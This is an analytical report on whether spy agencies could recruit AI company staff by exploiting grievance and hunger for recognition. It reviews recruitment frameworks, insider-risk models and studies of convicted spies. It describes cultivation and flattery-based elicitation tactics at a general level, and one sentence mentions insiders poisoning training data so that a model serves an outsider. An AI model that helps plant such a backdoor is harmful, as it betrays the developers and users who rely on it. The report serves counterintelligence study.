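# Grievance and the need for recognition as a way to recruit AI company staff for espionage

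## What the ego lever means and how spies are recruited

Espionage is the secret collection of information that its owner wants to protect. Some of it is done through hacking and interception, but a good deal still depends on insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets, who pass on what they can see or copy. A handler is the intelligence officer or go-between who recruits an insider and then directs them.

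The ego lever is the use of a person's wish for esteem, or hurt at lacking it, to win their cooperation. Handlers have long believed that it can win over insiders. Someone who feels passed over or badly treated may warm to a stranger who offers the praise or sympathy that an employer withholds. It is reasonable to ask whether this would work on people who build AI systems, because they now hold secrets that governments want and their industry has had public quarrels over credit, safety and the way people left. But the idea comes from government service, much of it during the Cold War, and rests on a list of motives that nobody derived from research.

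### MICE and its origin

That list is MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Some versions have "compromise", meaning blackmail, instead of coercion. Accounts of its origin conflict. ASIS International's *All About MICE*, a short training page from an association of security professionals, credits the CIA, while ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, credits the FBI. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney and Irvin (2016) traced the earliest printed version to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States in 1979. They suspect that the idea was common before he wrote it down.

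MICE is trade lore, as the uncertainty suggests, and its emphasis has shifted over time. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, warned its trainee recruiters in capital letters not to try to buy people. By 2013 the average CIA officer would have ranked money first among the reasons for spying, according to Burkett's article in the CIA's own journal, *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*.

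Burkett thinks the MICE list is no longer useful because it trains officers to look for a weakness and exploit it, which leads them to misread people whose reasons are mixed. Burkett would replace it with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's findings on ordinary persuasion, such as the tendency to return favours and to agree with people one likes. Charney and Irvin object that the four categories are so broad that an analyst can fit almost any spy into one of them after the fact and mistake the label for an explanation ("Hanssen was arrogant"). They think MICE is of little use for predicting who will spy.

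### Hurt pride and hunger for esteem

Ego is the most loosely defined of the four levers. Levchenko used it to mean a taste for challenge and adventure, which has little to do with feeling wronged. Burkett uses it to mean an agent's self-confidence, which a handler can build up, and then adds revenge as part of the same dynamic. Burkett's examples are all people with a complaint: a disgruntled diplomat, a military officer passed over for refusing to play politics, an intelligence officer sidelined by a drinking problem, and a law enforcement official who has to moonlight as a security guard.

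The first serious attempt to sort this out came from the US Defense Department. In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who had run a family spy ring for the Soviet Union, and the department afterwards set up a research centre, PERSEREC, to study such cases. As Charney and Irvin recount, PERSEREC's 1992 report drew on 120 cases and broke ego into three motives:

- disgruntlement or revenge, which is resentment at an employer or country over some perceived injustice, such as a missed promotion, poor pay or a lack of recognition
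- ingratiation, the wish to please another person
- thrills and self-importance, including the pleasure of putting one over on colleagues

In their account of disgruntlement, the injustice need not be real, so long as the person believes in it and takes it personally. The anger can also be limited to a narrow target, such as their employer. Charney, a psychiatrist who interviewed several convicted spies, observed that those who acted out of resentment towards their own agency often still thought of themselves as patriots who had meant their country no harm.

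PERSEREC divides the wish for recognition between two categories. Lack of recognition appears under disgruntlement, as a cause of anger, while the wish to feel important appears under thrills. This report instead treats recognition-seeking as a separate motive, meaning the wish to have others acknowledge one's ability or contribution. Disgruntlement here means resentment, disappointment or a feeling of betrayal over treatment, usually at work. A person can have either motive without the other. An engineer may, for example, resent a broken promise about pay without caring much about praise. A handler would presumably respond to disgruntlement with sympathy and to recognition-seeking with flattery, so evidence that one approach works does not show that the other does.

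Ego is also hard to separate from other motives. Charney and Irvin point out that money and ideology may both serve a spy's self-regard, which leaves only coercion clearly separate from it. If so, almost every spy has an ego motive, and we learn almost nothing by finding one in a particular case. Mixed motives make the problem worse. According to ASIS International, Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the KGB, felt before he first approached Soviet intelligence that the Bureau had overlooked his contributions. He also collected roughly $1.4 million in cash and diamonds, and we can't tell from these two facts how much each motive contributed to his betrayal.

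### Who makes the first move

People come to espionage by different routes, and the ego lever has a different part in each.

A volunteer makes the first approach, typically by contacting a foreign embassy or official. Most Americans caught spying in the second half of the twentieth century were volunteers. Others were recruited by family or friends. Walker's son Michael, a Navy seaman, testified that he spied for the money and to please his father, a clear case of ingratiation. A foreign service made the first approach in fewer than a quarter of the American cases. The East German Stasi also recruited this way in its "Romeo" operations, in which agents courted lonely secretaries in West German offices. The secretaries' affection was often genuine.

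Any grievance that leads a volunteer to make contact has its effect before a handler is involved. A handler's flattery therefore cannot have caused the approach, but it can affect what the volunteer does next, as the best-documented case of the period shows. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make a single trade, information on suspected double agents for $50,000. Burkett quotes the account of Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who received him. Cherkashin paid, made no threats, and told Ames that his safety was the KGB's only concern. Ames then wrote down the names of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He had come for money, but reassurance seems to have persuaded him to hand over the names. This account comes from Cherkashin's memoir, however, and a retired handler has every reason to remember the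 meeting as proof of his own skill.

Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* draws the same contrast between the walk-in, who may offer everything at once, and the source whom an officer cultivates over a long period. Slow recruitment can produce stronger loyalty because the bond forms before the spying begins. If the ego lever is a way to recruit sources, and not merely to keep them content, it must play a part in these slow recruitments.

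### The stages of recruitment

CIA training divides the slow route into six steps, which Burkett sets out. In plain words they run as follows.

**Spotting** is finding people who could supply what the service wants. Job and access matter at this point, and character hardly at all.

**Assessing** means checking whether the person has that access and starting to judge their motives, weak points and suitability. Most candidates drop out early. According to *Clearance Holders*, an awareness text for Americans with security clearances, services narrow a large number of contacts down to the one or two who may be susceptible.

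**Cultivation**, which the CIA calls "developing," is the gradual building of a relationship before the recruiter proposes anything improper. It may look like friendship or professional interest.

**Asking** is the recruitment proper. By then the person has usually sensed that something about the friendship is not right.

**Handling** starts once the person agrees, and consists of meetings, instructions, payment and encouragement. In the sixth step, the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends the relationship.

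The ego lever first matters when an officer assesses a potential source, and it matters more during cultivation. Burkett notes that an officer who builds a warm relationship with someone tends to learn where that person has low self-esteem or feels undervalued, and calls this key knowledge for a recruiter. The officer moves from acquaintance to friend to confidant, hoping to become one of the few people who seem to understand the source. Burkett thinks flattery and a chance to retaliate may lead someone to start spying, but doubts that they keep a source working for decades. This is a practitioner's judgement, based on one service's experience of recruiting foreigners abroad, and other services may work differently.

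Cultivation is hard for the target to recognise because little of it is odd. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, on protecting executives. He says an approach rarely opens with a request for secrets and may begin at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. The warning signs he lists are a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive work, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep things quiet. None of these signs is specific to people with a grievance.

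### What AI staff can give away

The best-known secret of an AI company is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without paying to train it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also includes training data and proprietary algorithms among the things a developer must keep confidential. It describes how someone with access to the training data may be able to plant material that makes the finished model serve an outsider, and it lists both insiders and nation-states among those who might try.

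Security specialists rank the threat from states high. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first for importance, and vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities was also among the priorities. (Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.)

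For the ego lever, whether a secret is a file or knowledge in someone's head matters more than any ranking. To take weights, an insider must copy a very large file past technical controls, knowing that it is theft. But an experienced researcher remembers which training methods worked, which failed expensively, and roughly what the company plans to build next. The researcher can reveal this a little at a time, in conversation with someone who seems to appreciate how clever they are. Flattery, if it works anywhere in this industry, is most likely to work for obtaining this kind of knowledge.

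By late 2026 the leading companies were treating the threat as real. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year by mid-November, against 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had hired 22, up from nine. Ma takes these figures from Reuters and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff.

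All this shows worry about insiders, but it is not evidence about grievance. In the securities filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned of job applicants with false identities and, as Constantin reports, of state-backed actors and competitors who could pressure employees. A false applicant has no grievance to exploit, and pressure is closer to the C in MICE than to the E.

### The claim in three parts

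The idea that intelligence services can recruit AI staff through wounded pride combines three claims, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

The first claim is that grievances are common among AI staff. Research on how the field shares out credit and the record of disputes at the companies both bear on this. Both are biased, because the quarrels that reach the newspapers are not typical and most resentment never leaves the office. A high number of grievances also wouldn't show whether staff are loyal, since complaining, resigning and whistleblowing are open routes that an organisation or the law provides, unlike spying.

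The second claim is that grievance makes betrayal likelier. It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from the files of convicted spies, because they cover only people who betrayed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that six in ten spies at an agency had resented their employer. If six in ten of their loyal colleagues resented it as well, resentment made no difference. If only one in ten colleagues did, a resentful employee was more than thirteen times as likely to spy as a contented one. The spies' files would be identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a comparison with colleagues. The timing of a complaint also matters, because a spy who complains of unfair treatment after arrest may be giving a motive or an excuse.

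The third claim is that handlers can exploit grievance through flattery and sympathy. A resentful person who volunteers to spy is evidence for the second claim but not for this one. Supporting evidence would be a case in which the intelligence service approached the recruit first and praised them before they agreed, or an experiment in which flattery changed what people were willing to do. Researchers would still need to show that aggrieved people are more open to flattery than others. If flattery works equally well on contented people, handlers have no particular reason to seek out unhappy ones.

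If grievance leads to betrayal but handlers contribute little, the main danger is an employee who walks into an embassy unprompted. Teaching staff to be wary of charming strangers will not stop that person.

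## Theories of how a grievance leads to betrayal

Many people resent their employer but almost none become spies, so a theory of betrayal has to explain what else is needed. Researchers who study insiders for the US government look mainly at the person and the workplace, while intelligence officers look at the bond between source and handler.

An invented case helps show how the theories differ. Ruth, a researcher at an AI company, spent a year on the experiments that made a new training method work, but her name is not on the paper her team published about it.

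### The critical path

One widely used account comes from Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which the CIA's journal published in 2015. They looked back over cases of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence, and found four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. Predispositions, which a person brings to the job. Examples are a disorder that affects judgement, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to criminals or hostile groups.
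2. Stressors, such as debt, a death in the family or a bad performance review.
3. Concerning behaviour that other people can see, such as lateness, rows with colleagues or security violations.
4. A poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the signs, investigate clumsily or dismiss the person abruptly.

The risk of a hostile act rises as these four factors accumulate. Very few employees show all four, and even they can leave the path if the organisation handles them well or their lives improve in other ways.

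Grievance is only one of many possible stressors. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian convicted of espionage, did most of his spying while his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. The figures closest to Ruth's situation come from an unpublished 2010 manuscript that Shaw and Sellers cite. In it, 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before they handed over secrets. The increase means little, because the handover comes later and leaves more time for something to go wrong. Shaw and Sellers give no matching figure for loyal colleagues, most of whom have probably had a poor review or a difficult workmate too.

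On this model Ruth is almost certainly harmless, because she has a stressor, the missing credit, but no predisposition. Now suppose she lost an earlier job for repeatedly breaking rules. After the paper comes out, she stops speaking to her team and copies project files to her own laptop. Her manager notices the silence and does nothing for two months. Then security staff find the files, question her as if she were a thief and suspend her. If the manager had asked in the first week what was wrong and had someone check the author list, that would probably have ended the sequence, even if the list turned out to need no change.

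Shaw and Sellers describe a real case of a clumsy response by an employer. A company fired its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and several years later he hacked its systems. After he was caught, he blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. That may be true, but he may also have said it to excuse himself.

The weakest part of the theory is the claim that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile acts, because an analyst who already knows that someone spied can usually find some sign of maladjustment in their past. Shaw and Sellers concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is not well established, and PERSEREC calls the critical path a descriptive framework, not a predictive model. *From Research to Practice and Back Again* (Shaw, 2024) added "social identity stress", a clash between an employee's norms and the organisation's,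 with disputes over pandemic health rules as the example. The framework now covers quarrels about principle as well as personal slights like Ruth's.

### Unmet expectations

Grievance is much more central in a model from CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) bases the model on 30 cases in which insiders set out to damage their employer's systems or harm someone there.

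One theory starts with an employee whose managers set few limits. The more freedom and recognition this person gets, the more they come to expect. Then a precipitating event takes some of it away, such as a new supervisor enforcing a neglected rule or a promotion going to somebody else. The employee becomes disgruntled because they get less than they expected. This shows in their behaviour, and the organisation responds with a sanction. Sanctions stop the behaviour in some people but make others more disgruntled, which leads to worse behaviour and further sanctions. Eventually the insider begins to prepare an attack, for example by creating a hidden account.

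Under the model, losing recognition should therefore be more dangerous than never having had it. Suppose Ruth has been named on every team paper for four years, whether or not she did much of the work, and a new director then restricts authorship without telling anyone. She complains angrily in the team chat. The director formally reprimands her and cuts her computing access, which gives her a second grievance. A written authorship rule at the start of the project would have prevented the first grievance, and talking to her instead of reprimanding her would have prevented the second.

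All 30 saboteurs had unmet expectations. But the definition covers any assumption about the organisation that turns out wrong, and it is hard to imagine an employee without one. More telling figures come from the larger set of 49 sabotage cases from which CERT drew the 30. Revenge motivated 84 percent of those insiders, and 92 percent attacked after a bad event at work, although other people had seen only 57 percent of them as disgruntled. Former employees made up 59 percent. (Shaw and Sellers give a figure of more than 80 percent for dismissed employees alone, which does not fit with this.)

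These people were saboteurs, however, and sabotage suits revenge because the victim feels it, whereas a spy has to avoid alerting the employer. Of the 30 saboteurs, 97 percent had already drawn the attention of supervisors or colleagues, which would make them poor long-term sources. Shaw and Sellers suggest that recruiters could use the critical path too, but note that a person's score might show that they are too risky to recruit.

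*Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) compared the 30 sabotage cases with nine espionage cases and concluded that both crimes were variations on the same behaviour. Its six main findings about what spies and saboteurs share include stressful events and rule-breaking that employers missed, but not unmet expectations. PERSEREC had picked the nine spies because they used computers, and the researchers sometimes inferred a motive when the files did not show one. The study is therefore weak evidence for applying the CERT model to espionage.

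The evidence for the remedies is weaker still. Moore and colleagues say that they learned much more about what organisations should not do than about what they should do, and that their advice on setting expectations and offering counselling is expert opinion. *Going Beyond Deterrence*, a later theory of computer abuse by insiders, separates financial motives from "expressive" ones, which arise when an employer breaks the psychological contract, the employee's unwritten understanding of what each side owes the other. It recommends targeted sanctions for financial motives. For expressive ones, its advice is similar to that of Moore and colleagues, which is to bring expectations closer to reality.

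### Four preconditions

Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, a US security training text apparently from the late 1990s, lists four conditions that must generally all be present before someone spies. The person needs an opportunity, which means both access to secrets and a way to reach somebody who wants them. They also need a motive. They must overcome the moral values, loyalty and fear of getting caught that hold most people back. Finally, something must trigger the betrayal.

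Heuer thinks that most people with access to classified information have the opportunity to betray it and that many have a motive, so only the inhibitions of conscience, loyalty and fear can explain why so few do. A grievance can affect several conditions at once. It can supply a motive, such as the wish to punish bosses who failed to recognise one's talent, and weaken loyalty by providing an excuse. Heuer gives a typical one: "I'm only getting back what they owe me." The event that triggers the betrayal may have nothing to do with the original complaint. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017) similarly lists personality, crisis and opportunity as the conditions for betrayal, and silent rage over a slight can be the crisis.

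Ruth knows the training method and has a former colleague at a rival company abroad who would be eager to learn it. She is angry, and has begun to tell herself that the company stole her work, so the method is partly hers to give away. Then the paper wins a prize, and her team goes out to celebrate without her. In this version, an apology and a corrected author list would matter mainly because she could no longer excuse a leak by telling herself that she was only taking back what was hers. She would still have the access and the contact, and perhaps some of the anger.

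This theory is useful as a checklist of places to intervene, but it is hard to test because observers can tell that an inhibition has failed only from the act that follows.

### Influence without a motive

All three of these theories could describe a person who never meets a handler. Burkett starts from the other end. The proposed replacement for MICE is RASCLS, named after Cialdini's six principles of influence:

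- reciprocation: people feel bound to repay a favour, even a small one such as help with a visa
- authority: they tend to go along with someone who seems to have standing and resources
- scarcity: an offer looks better when it may soon disappear
- commitment and consistency: having agreed to something minor, they want their later conduct to match
- liking: they agree more readily with people who resemble them and praise them
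- social proof: they take their cue from what others have done

Grievance is not on the list. Burkett argues that officers who understand these principles could recruit from a wider population than just people with the weaknesses MICE covers.

One of Burkett's examples is Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA in the 1950s. On the MICE account, Popov sold secrets to support a wife and a mistress. Burkett points out that Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of an admired older brother, helped him look competent at his job, and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants. That belief was a grievance, though on behalf of other people.

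Like MICE, these principles are broad enough to fit almost any recruitment in hindsight, though they make a persuasive story. Their experimental support also comes from everyday requests. Cialdini's own illustration is buying two chocolate bars from a Boy Scout who had first offered him a more expensive circus ticket, whereas a spy risks a long prison sentence. Burkett answers that commitments grow in steps. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators led some American airmen from admitting that life in the United States was imperfect to confessing to war crimes they had not committed. Unlike those prisoners, Ruth can walk away from a conversation.

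Suppose Ruth meets a consultant at a conference who admires her earlier papers. He pays her generously for a summary of published research, they become friends, and some months later he starts asking about unpublished work. Correcting the author list would make Ruth happier but might not stop this, because she would still have the friend, the fees and the habit of answering. The same approach might have worked even if she had been first author all along. An early, ordinary conversation with the company's security staff about the consultant's offer would end it, but that depends on her expecting help from them rather than suspicion.

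### Why praise and sympathy might work

An FBI brochure (2015) describes how flattery is used in elicitation, which is conversation designed to draw out information without the other person noticing. The FBI says elicitation works partly because people want to feel appreciated and tend to say more when praised. Its example of flattery is "I bet you were the key person in designing this new product." A related technique is to listen while people complain or brag, and to tell them that their feelings are justified. In one scenario, a stranger at a social event complains about his own job and asks whether others like theirs. He may be looking for a disgruntled employee. The FBI suggests responding to elicitation by changing the subject, asking "Why do you ask?", or pointing to public sources, and reporting the conversation to a security officer.

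Elicitation does not require betrayal, since the target may never realise they gave anything away. Getting someone to spy knowingly is harder, and according to the theories, praise and sympathy could help in four ways.

Praise gives the person esteem they are not getting at work. If Ruth's colleagues ignore her year of experiments, she will enjoy the company of someone who understands them. Sympathy confirms her belief that she was wronged. On her own, she may doubt that her contribution merited authorship, but a friend's indignation on her behalf removes that doubt. Attention and kindness also create a sense of obligation, because people want to help those who were good to them when others were not. Finally, a sympathetic listener can make disloyalty seem fair. People more easily believe the excuse Heuer describes, that their employer owes it to them, when someone else says it first.

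Esteem and a sense of debt should work on nearly anyone. Confirming that an employee was wronged and offering a chance for revenge should work only on someone with a grievance. If aggrieved people really are easier to recruit, these last two should explain why, and sympathy should matter more than praise.

There are also reasons to doubt this. Authorship is valuable because other researchers and future employers see it. A handler can offer only private admiration, and a researcher who wants the field to know what she did would find that a poor substitute. Sympathy can also calm people down. Ruth might complain to the consultant for an evening, feel better and go back to work.

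US security bodies nonetheless treat the link between grievance and recruitment as settled. A Cold War guide, quoted in MuckRock's *Read the FBI's guide to how Soviet spies recruit American assets*, warned that an intelligence officer who senses dissatisfaction will "zero in on this discontent". According to *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage* (2021), by INSA, an association of intelligence and security professionals, foreign powers can manipulate anger over real or imagined unfair treatment. The FBI's *The Insider Threat*, a brochure for managers, lists lack of recognition and vulnerability to flattery among the personal factors that may make spying more likely, and adds that most people with such signs never commit a crime. These warnings may well reflect experience with real cases, but they include no data on how often the approach works or whether it works better on unhappy people.

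### Telling the theories apart

In the CERT model, the grievance drives the act. Heuer treats it as one possible source of motive and excuse, and Shaw and Sellers treat it as one stressor among many. For Burkett, the relationship with the handler leads a person to spy, and a grievance is mainly useful for the handler to know about. Both kinds of explanation could be right about different spies, but the relationship cannot explain why volunteers, who make up most of the known American cases, first make contact.

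For people whom an intelligence service approached, the most useful evidence would be when their grievance began. If grievance drives recruitment, signs of it, such as an email or a formal complaint, should date from before the handler appeared. If the relationship with the handler drives it, many recruits should have been reasonably content at first and grown bitter as the friendship deepened. Bitterness after arrest fits either theory, because a sympathetic handler may have spent years encouraging it.

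Evidence about why sources stop spying would also help distinguish these theories. If grievance drives the spying, it should falter when the employer finally promotes the spy or corrects the original wrong. On Burkett's account, a change of handler should matter more, because the new officer has to earn the trust that the old one had. The material a source hands over is also a clue. Someone out for revenge should choose whatever hurts the employer or embarrasses a particular boss, while someone acting out of friendship or obligation should bring what the handler asks for.

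Comparing offenders with their colleagues would be better than any of this. When a company cancels a project and takes credit away from the whole team, every member suffers the same slight, so researchers could ask how those who went on to do harm differed from the rest. Band and colleagues recommended collecting base rates of this kind in 2006. They also recognised that espionage is too rare for ordinary sampling; a researcher could follow a thousand aggrieved teams without finding a spy.

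## What studies of convicted spies found about resentment and recognition

The fullest public count of spies' motives comes from PERSEREC, the Defense Department centre that split ego into disgruntlement, ingratiation and thrills. Since 1987 it has kept a database on Americans who spied. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 people, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209. Courts convicted most of them, but the database also includes people who fled, died or received immunity before a trial, if the evidence against them was clear.

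### Counting motives

PERSEREC's coders worked mainly from press reports, biographies and published case histories. They noted every motive they could find for each person and picked one as primary when there were several. Herbig admits that this choice was subjective, since the coders did not interview the spies.

By 2017 their scheme listed recognition and disgruntlement as separate motives. The recognition a spy wants can be public, such as an award or a better job, or private, such as the satisfaction of advising someone powerful. A handler can easily supply the private kind.

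Herbig sorts the 209 by when they began spying. The percentages below are shares of the people in each period.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Disgruntlement was the only or main motive | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Recognition was the only or main motive | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Disgruntlement played some part | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
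| Recognition played some part | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |
| Money played some part | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |

Herbig's percentages for motives of any strength are lower because they are shares of all the motives recorded, not of all the spies. Since 1990, 18 of the 67 spies (27 percent) wanted recognition, but recognition makes up 13 percent of the 134 motives recorded. Likewise, divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, make up 22 percent of recent motives, but 45 percent of recent spies had them.

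On these figures, resentment was fairly common among spies but seldom the main reason for spying. It was the only or main motive for 27 of the 209 spies (13 percent), 11 of whom had no other motive. It played some part for 59 (28 percent). Money was the only or main motive for 102.

Recognition was almost never the main motive, but the share of spies who had it as a motive rose from 3 percent in the earliest group to 27 percent in the latest. Part of the rise probably comes from the coding, because coders recorded about 1.5 motives per person for the earliest group and two for the latest, which raises the figure for every secondary motive. This can't explain the whole rise, because recognition also grew from 2 to 13 percent of all recorded motives. The latest group also includes seven leakers, where the earlier groups had none, and 15 people coded only as foreign agents or export-control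 violators, compared with three in the earliest group. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a change in who counts as a spy, and 18 people are too few to support much of a trend.

The two motives also overlap, so adding 30 percent to 27 does not show that most recent spies had at least one of them. Herbig does not say how many people had both. The share with at least one could be anywhere from 31 percent (21 of the 67), if the overlap was as large as the figures allow, to 57 percent (38 of the 67), if nobody had both.

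The case of William Kampiles, described in Wilder's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), is a good example of how hard it is to separate resentment from the need for recognition. Kampiles joined the CIA at 22 as a watch officer, after it had turned him down for training as a case officer, someone who recruits and runs spies. He despised the work and clashed with his supervisor. He smuggled out a top-secret satellite manual, partly to get the supervisor into trouble when someone noticed it was missing. In 1978, after resigning under pressure, he sold it to the Soviets in Athens for $3,000. He then told a former CIA colleague about the contact, because he imagined that the agency would see he was fit to be a case officer and use him as a double agent.

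A researcher coding Kampiles's motives could reasonably record disgruntlement, recognition, money and thrills. But he wanted the CIA's recognition, which Soviet praise could not have given him.

### Who made the approach

Herbig's figures also limit how much handlers can have contributed. Of the 66 people since 1990 whose route into espionage is known, 39 volunteered, friends recruited eight, relatives recruited three, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16, or about a quarter. For the whole period since 1947, foreign services recruited 57 of 207, or 28 percent, a slightly higher share than in the early PERSEREC tally that *Espionage: Why Does It Happen?* reproduces.

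Herbig does not break down motives by route, so it is unclear whether most of the resentful spies volunteered or were recruited. Even if all 16 had a grievance, they would still be a minority of recent spies.

That limit may be a little too low, because a spy's friend can also be his handler. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, met Tai Shen Kuo at a party in 2006. Kuo owned a furniture import business and was secretly collecting information for a contact in China. He told Bergersen he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and needed partners like him. Bergersen was thinking of retiring and hoped for such a job. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas, and asked first for public reports, then for restricted ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan.

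Herbig thinks money was Bergersen's first motive, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps just as important, the recognition and career boost that the partnership promised. Nothing in Herbig's account suggests that the Pentagon had treated Bergersen badly. His case is therefore a reasonable example of someone who wanted recognition without being disgruntled, and of a handler who used that. If all the friends who recruited spies since 1990 were go-betweens like Kuo, which is unlikely, handlers would have found 24 of the 66 spies, or 36 percent.

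Two of Wilder's cases show a grievance and a handler coming together in a different order.

Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force linguist in West Berlin, had a grievance before he set out to defect in 1983. He had lost his certification as a language instructor, which he blamed on his supervisors' ill will, and had just been through a bitter visit home. One night every friend he asked refused to go out with him. In a bar he read about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to mainland China and received a hero's parade. He took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie and walked across.

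The East Germans persuaded him to go back to his base as a spy. In his memoir, one of them tells him he could achieve little in East Germany but could make a great difference inside the US Air Force. He later said that each time he took information out, he felt he was slapping his supervisors in the face.

Carney crossed the border out of resentment, intending to defect, but an appeal to his importance seems to have persuaded him to become a source instead. Few documented cases come closer to showing that appeals to ego work as handlers believe they do. But the account of that conversation comes from a book Carney self-published 30 years later, and he had already offered himself to East Germany before anyone flattered him.

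Sharon Scranage, a CIA secretary and administrator, met her handler before she had a grievance against the agency. Her managers praised her work and found her pleasant. Two days after she arrived at a post in Africa in 1983, an acquaintance introduced her to the man who became her handler. He began an affair with her, used affection and fear to control her, and worked to destroy her trust in the CIA. He told her that her most senior manager was to blame for the position she was in. If an investigator had asked Scranage about the CIA a year later, she might well have sounded disgruntled, but her handler had created that grievance.

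Scranage's case fits Burkett's emphasis on the relationship better than it fits any theory in which grievance comes first. But Wilder chose these cases to illustrate psychological points, so they don't show which order is more common.

### Crises before the spying began

Herbig also records problems in the spies' lives in the six months before they started spying. Debt was by far the most common, reportedly affecting 68 of the 209, about a third. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair, 19 had separated or divorced, and seven had lost a relative or close friend.

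An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the spying for 16 people, and a conflict for another 16. "Conflict" includes quarrels outside work, so at most 8 percent of the spies are known to have started because of a clash at work, though 28 percent had disgruntlement as a motive.

Many of the resentful spies may have been angry for years without a single triggering incident, or the incident may never have reached the newspapers. Herbig warns that much of the data on crises is missing, so all these figures are minimums. The list of triggers has no separate entry for missing a promotion or being denied credit for work, so a coder who read about either would have had to record it as a conflict or leave it out.

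### The British study

Britain's nearest equivalent is the *Insider Data Collection Study*, published in 2013 by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's adviser on protective security. According to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, the study analysed UK and overseas cases to find out how and why they happened and what could have prevented them. It counts revenge and the desire for recognition as separate motives, which helps distinguish people seeking praise from those acting on a grievance.

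Its results are less informative about espionage than its name suggests, because CPNI uses "insider" for anyone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* includes cases of fraud, sabotage and illegal searches of records. An accounts clerk who steals from a supplier and an official who passes secrets to a foreign service could both count towards the same totals. Revenge may well be a more common motive for sabotage than for spying, for the reasons discussed with the CERT model, so a figure for all insiders could overstate or understate its role in spying.

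The British material is more useful on timing. *Understanding insider threats*, published by CPNI's successor, NPSA, highlights employees in the study who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties changed later. The cause could have been a grievance that developed after they were hired, but it could equally have been debt, a new relationship or a change of political belief.

### What imprisoned spies told interviewers

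Press reports rarely reveal what a spy felt, so US intelligence agencies also studied spies directly through Project Slammer, which began in 1983. Researchers interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies and assessed them psychologically. Wilder cites the project's reports to support the model of personality, crisis and opportunity.

Wounded pride can contribute to the first two. The narcissist is the most relevant of the personality types Wilder describes. Narcissists have an exaggerated self-regard that hides a constant insecurity. Their need for affirmation makes them easy to manipulate for anyone whose admiration they want, particularly someone powerful. They also tend to believe that colleagues who get ahead of them have stolen something rightfully theirs. On this account, the people who most want praise also most resent going without it. If many spies are like this, disgruntlement and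 recognition should overlap heavily in Herbig's data.

Wilder's example is Jonathan Pollard, a civilian Navy analyst who spied for Israel in 1984 and 1985. As a student he had boasted that he was an agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Later he got a Navy assignment by inventing a master's degree and valuable contacts in South Africa. After his arrest he compared himself to an Israeli pilot abandoned in enemy territory. Pollard had heated arguments with his supervisor shortly before he began spying, but he had fantasized about intelligence work long before any quarrel with the Navy, so fairer treatment probably would not have satisfied him.

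Wilder also says that most people with these traits never commit a crime. A contained form of narcissism can help salespeople, politicians and case officers do their jobs, so some recruiters presumably have it too.

The crisis can be invisible to everyone else. Jim Nicholson was a CIA officer with a successful career and a middle-class income, but he felt humiliated because he had no savings and couldn't give his children a more affluent life. He volunteered to spy for Russia in 1994. Wilder thinks humiliation at being constantly outperformed by colleagues can be as painful as losing a job or a marriage. An employer might never learn of this humiliation, because the employee has no complaint to make.

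Charney (2010), in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, goes further than Wilder and concludes that espionage in general is rooted in an intolerable sense of personal failure, as each spy privately defines it. He draws mainly on three captured spies, Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan, whose defence lawyers had hired him as a consultant. He could see each of them for up to two hours a week over a year. He also studied published accounts of most other American cases.

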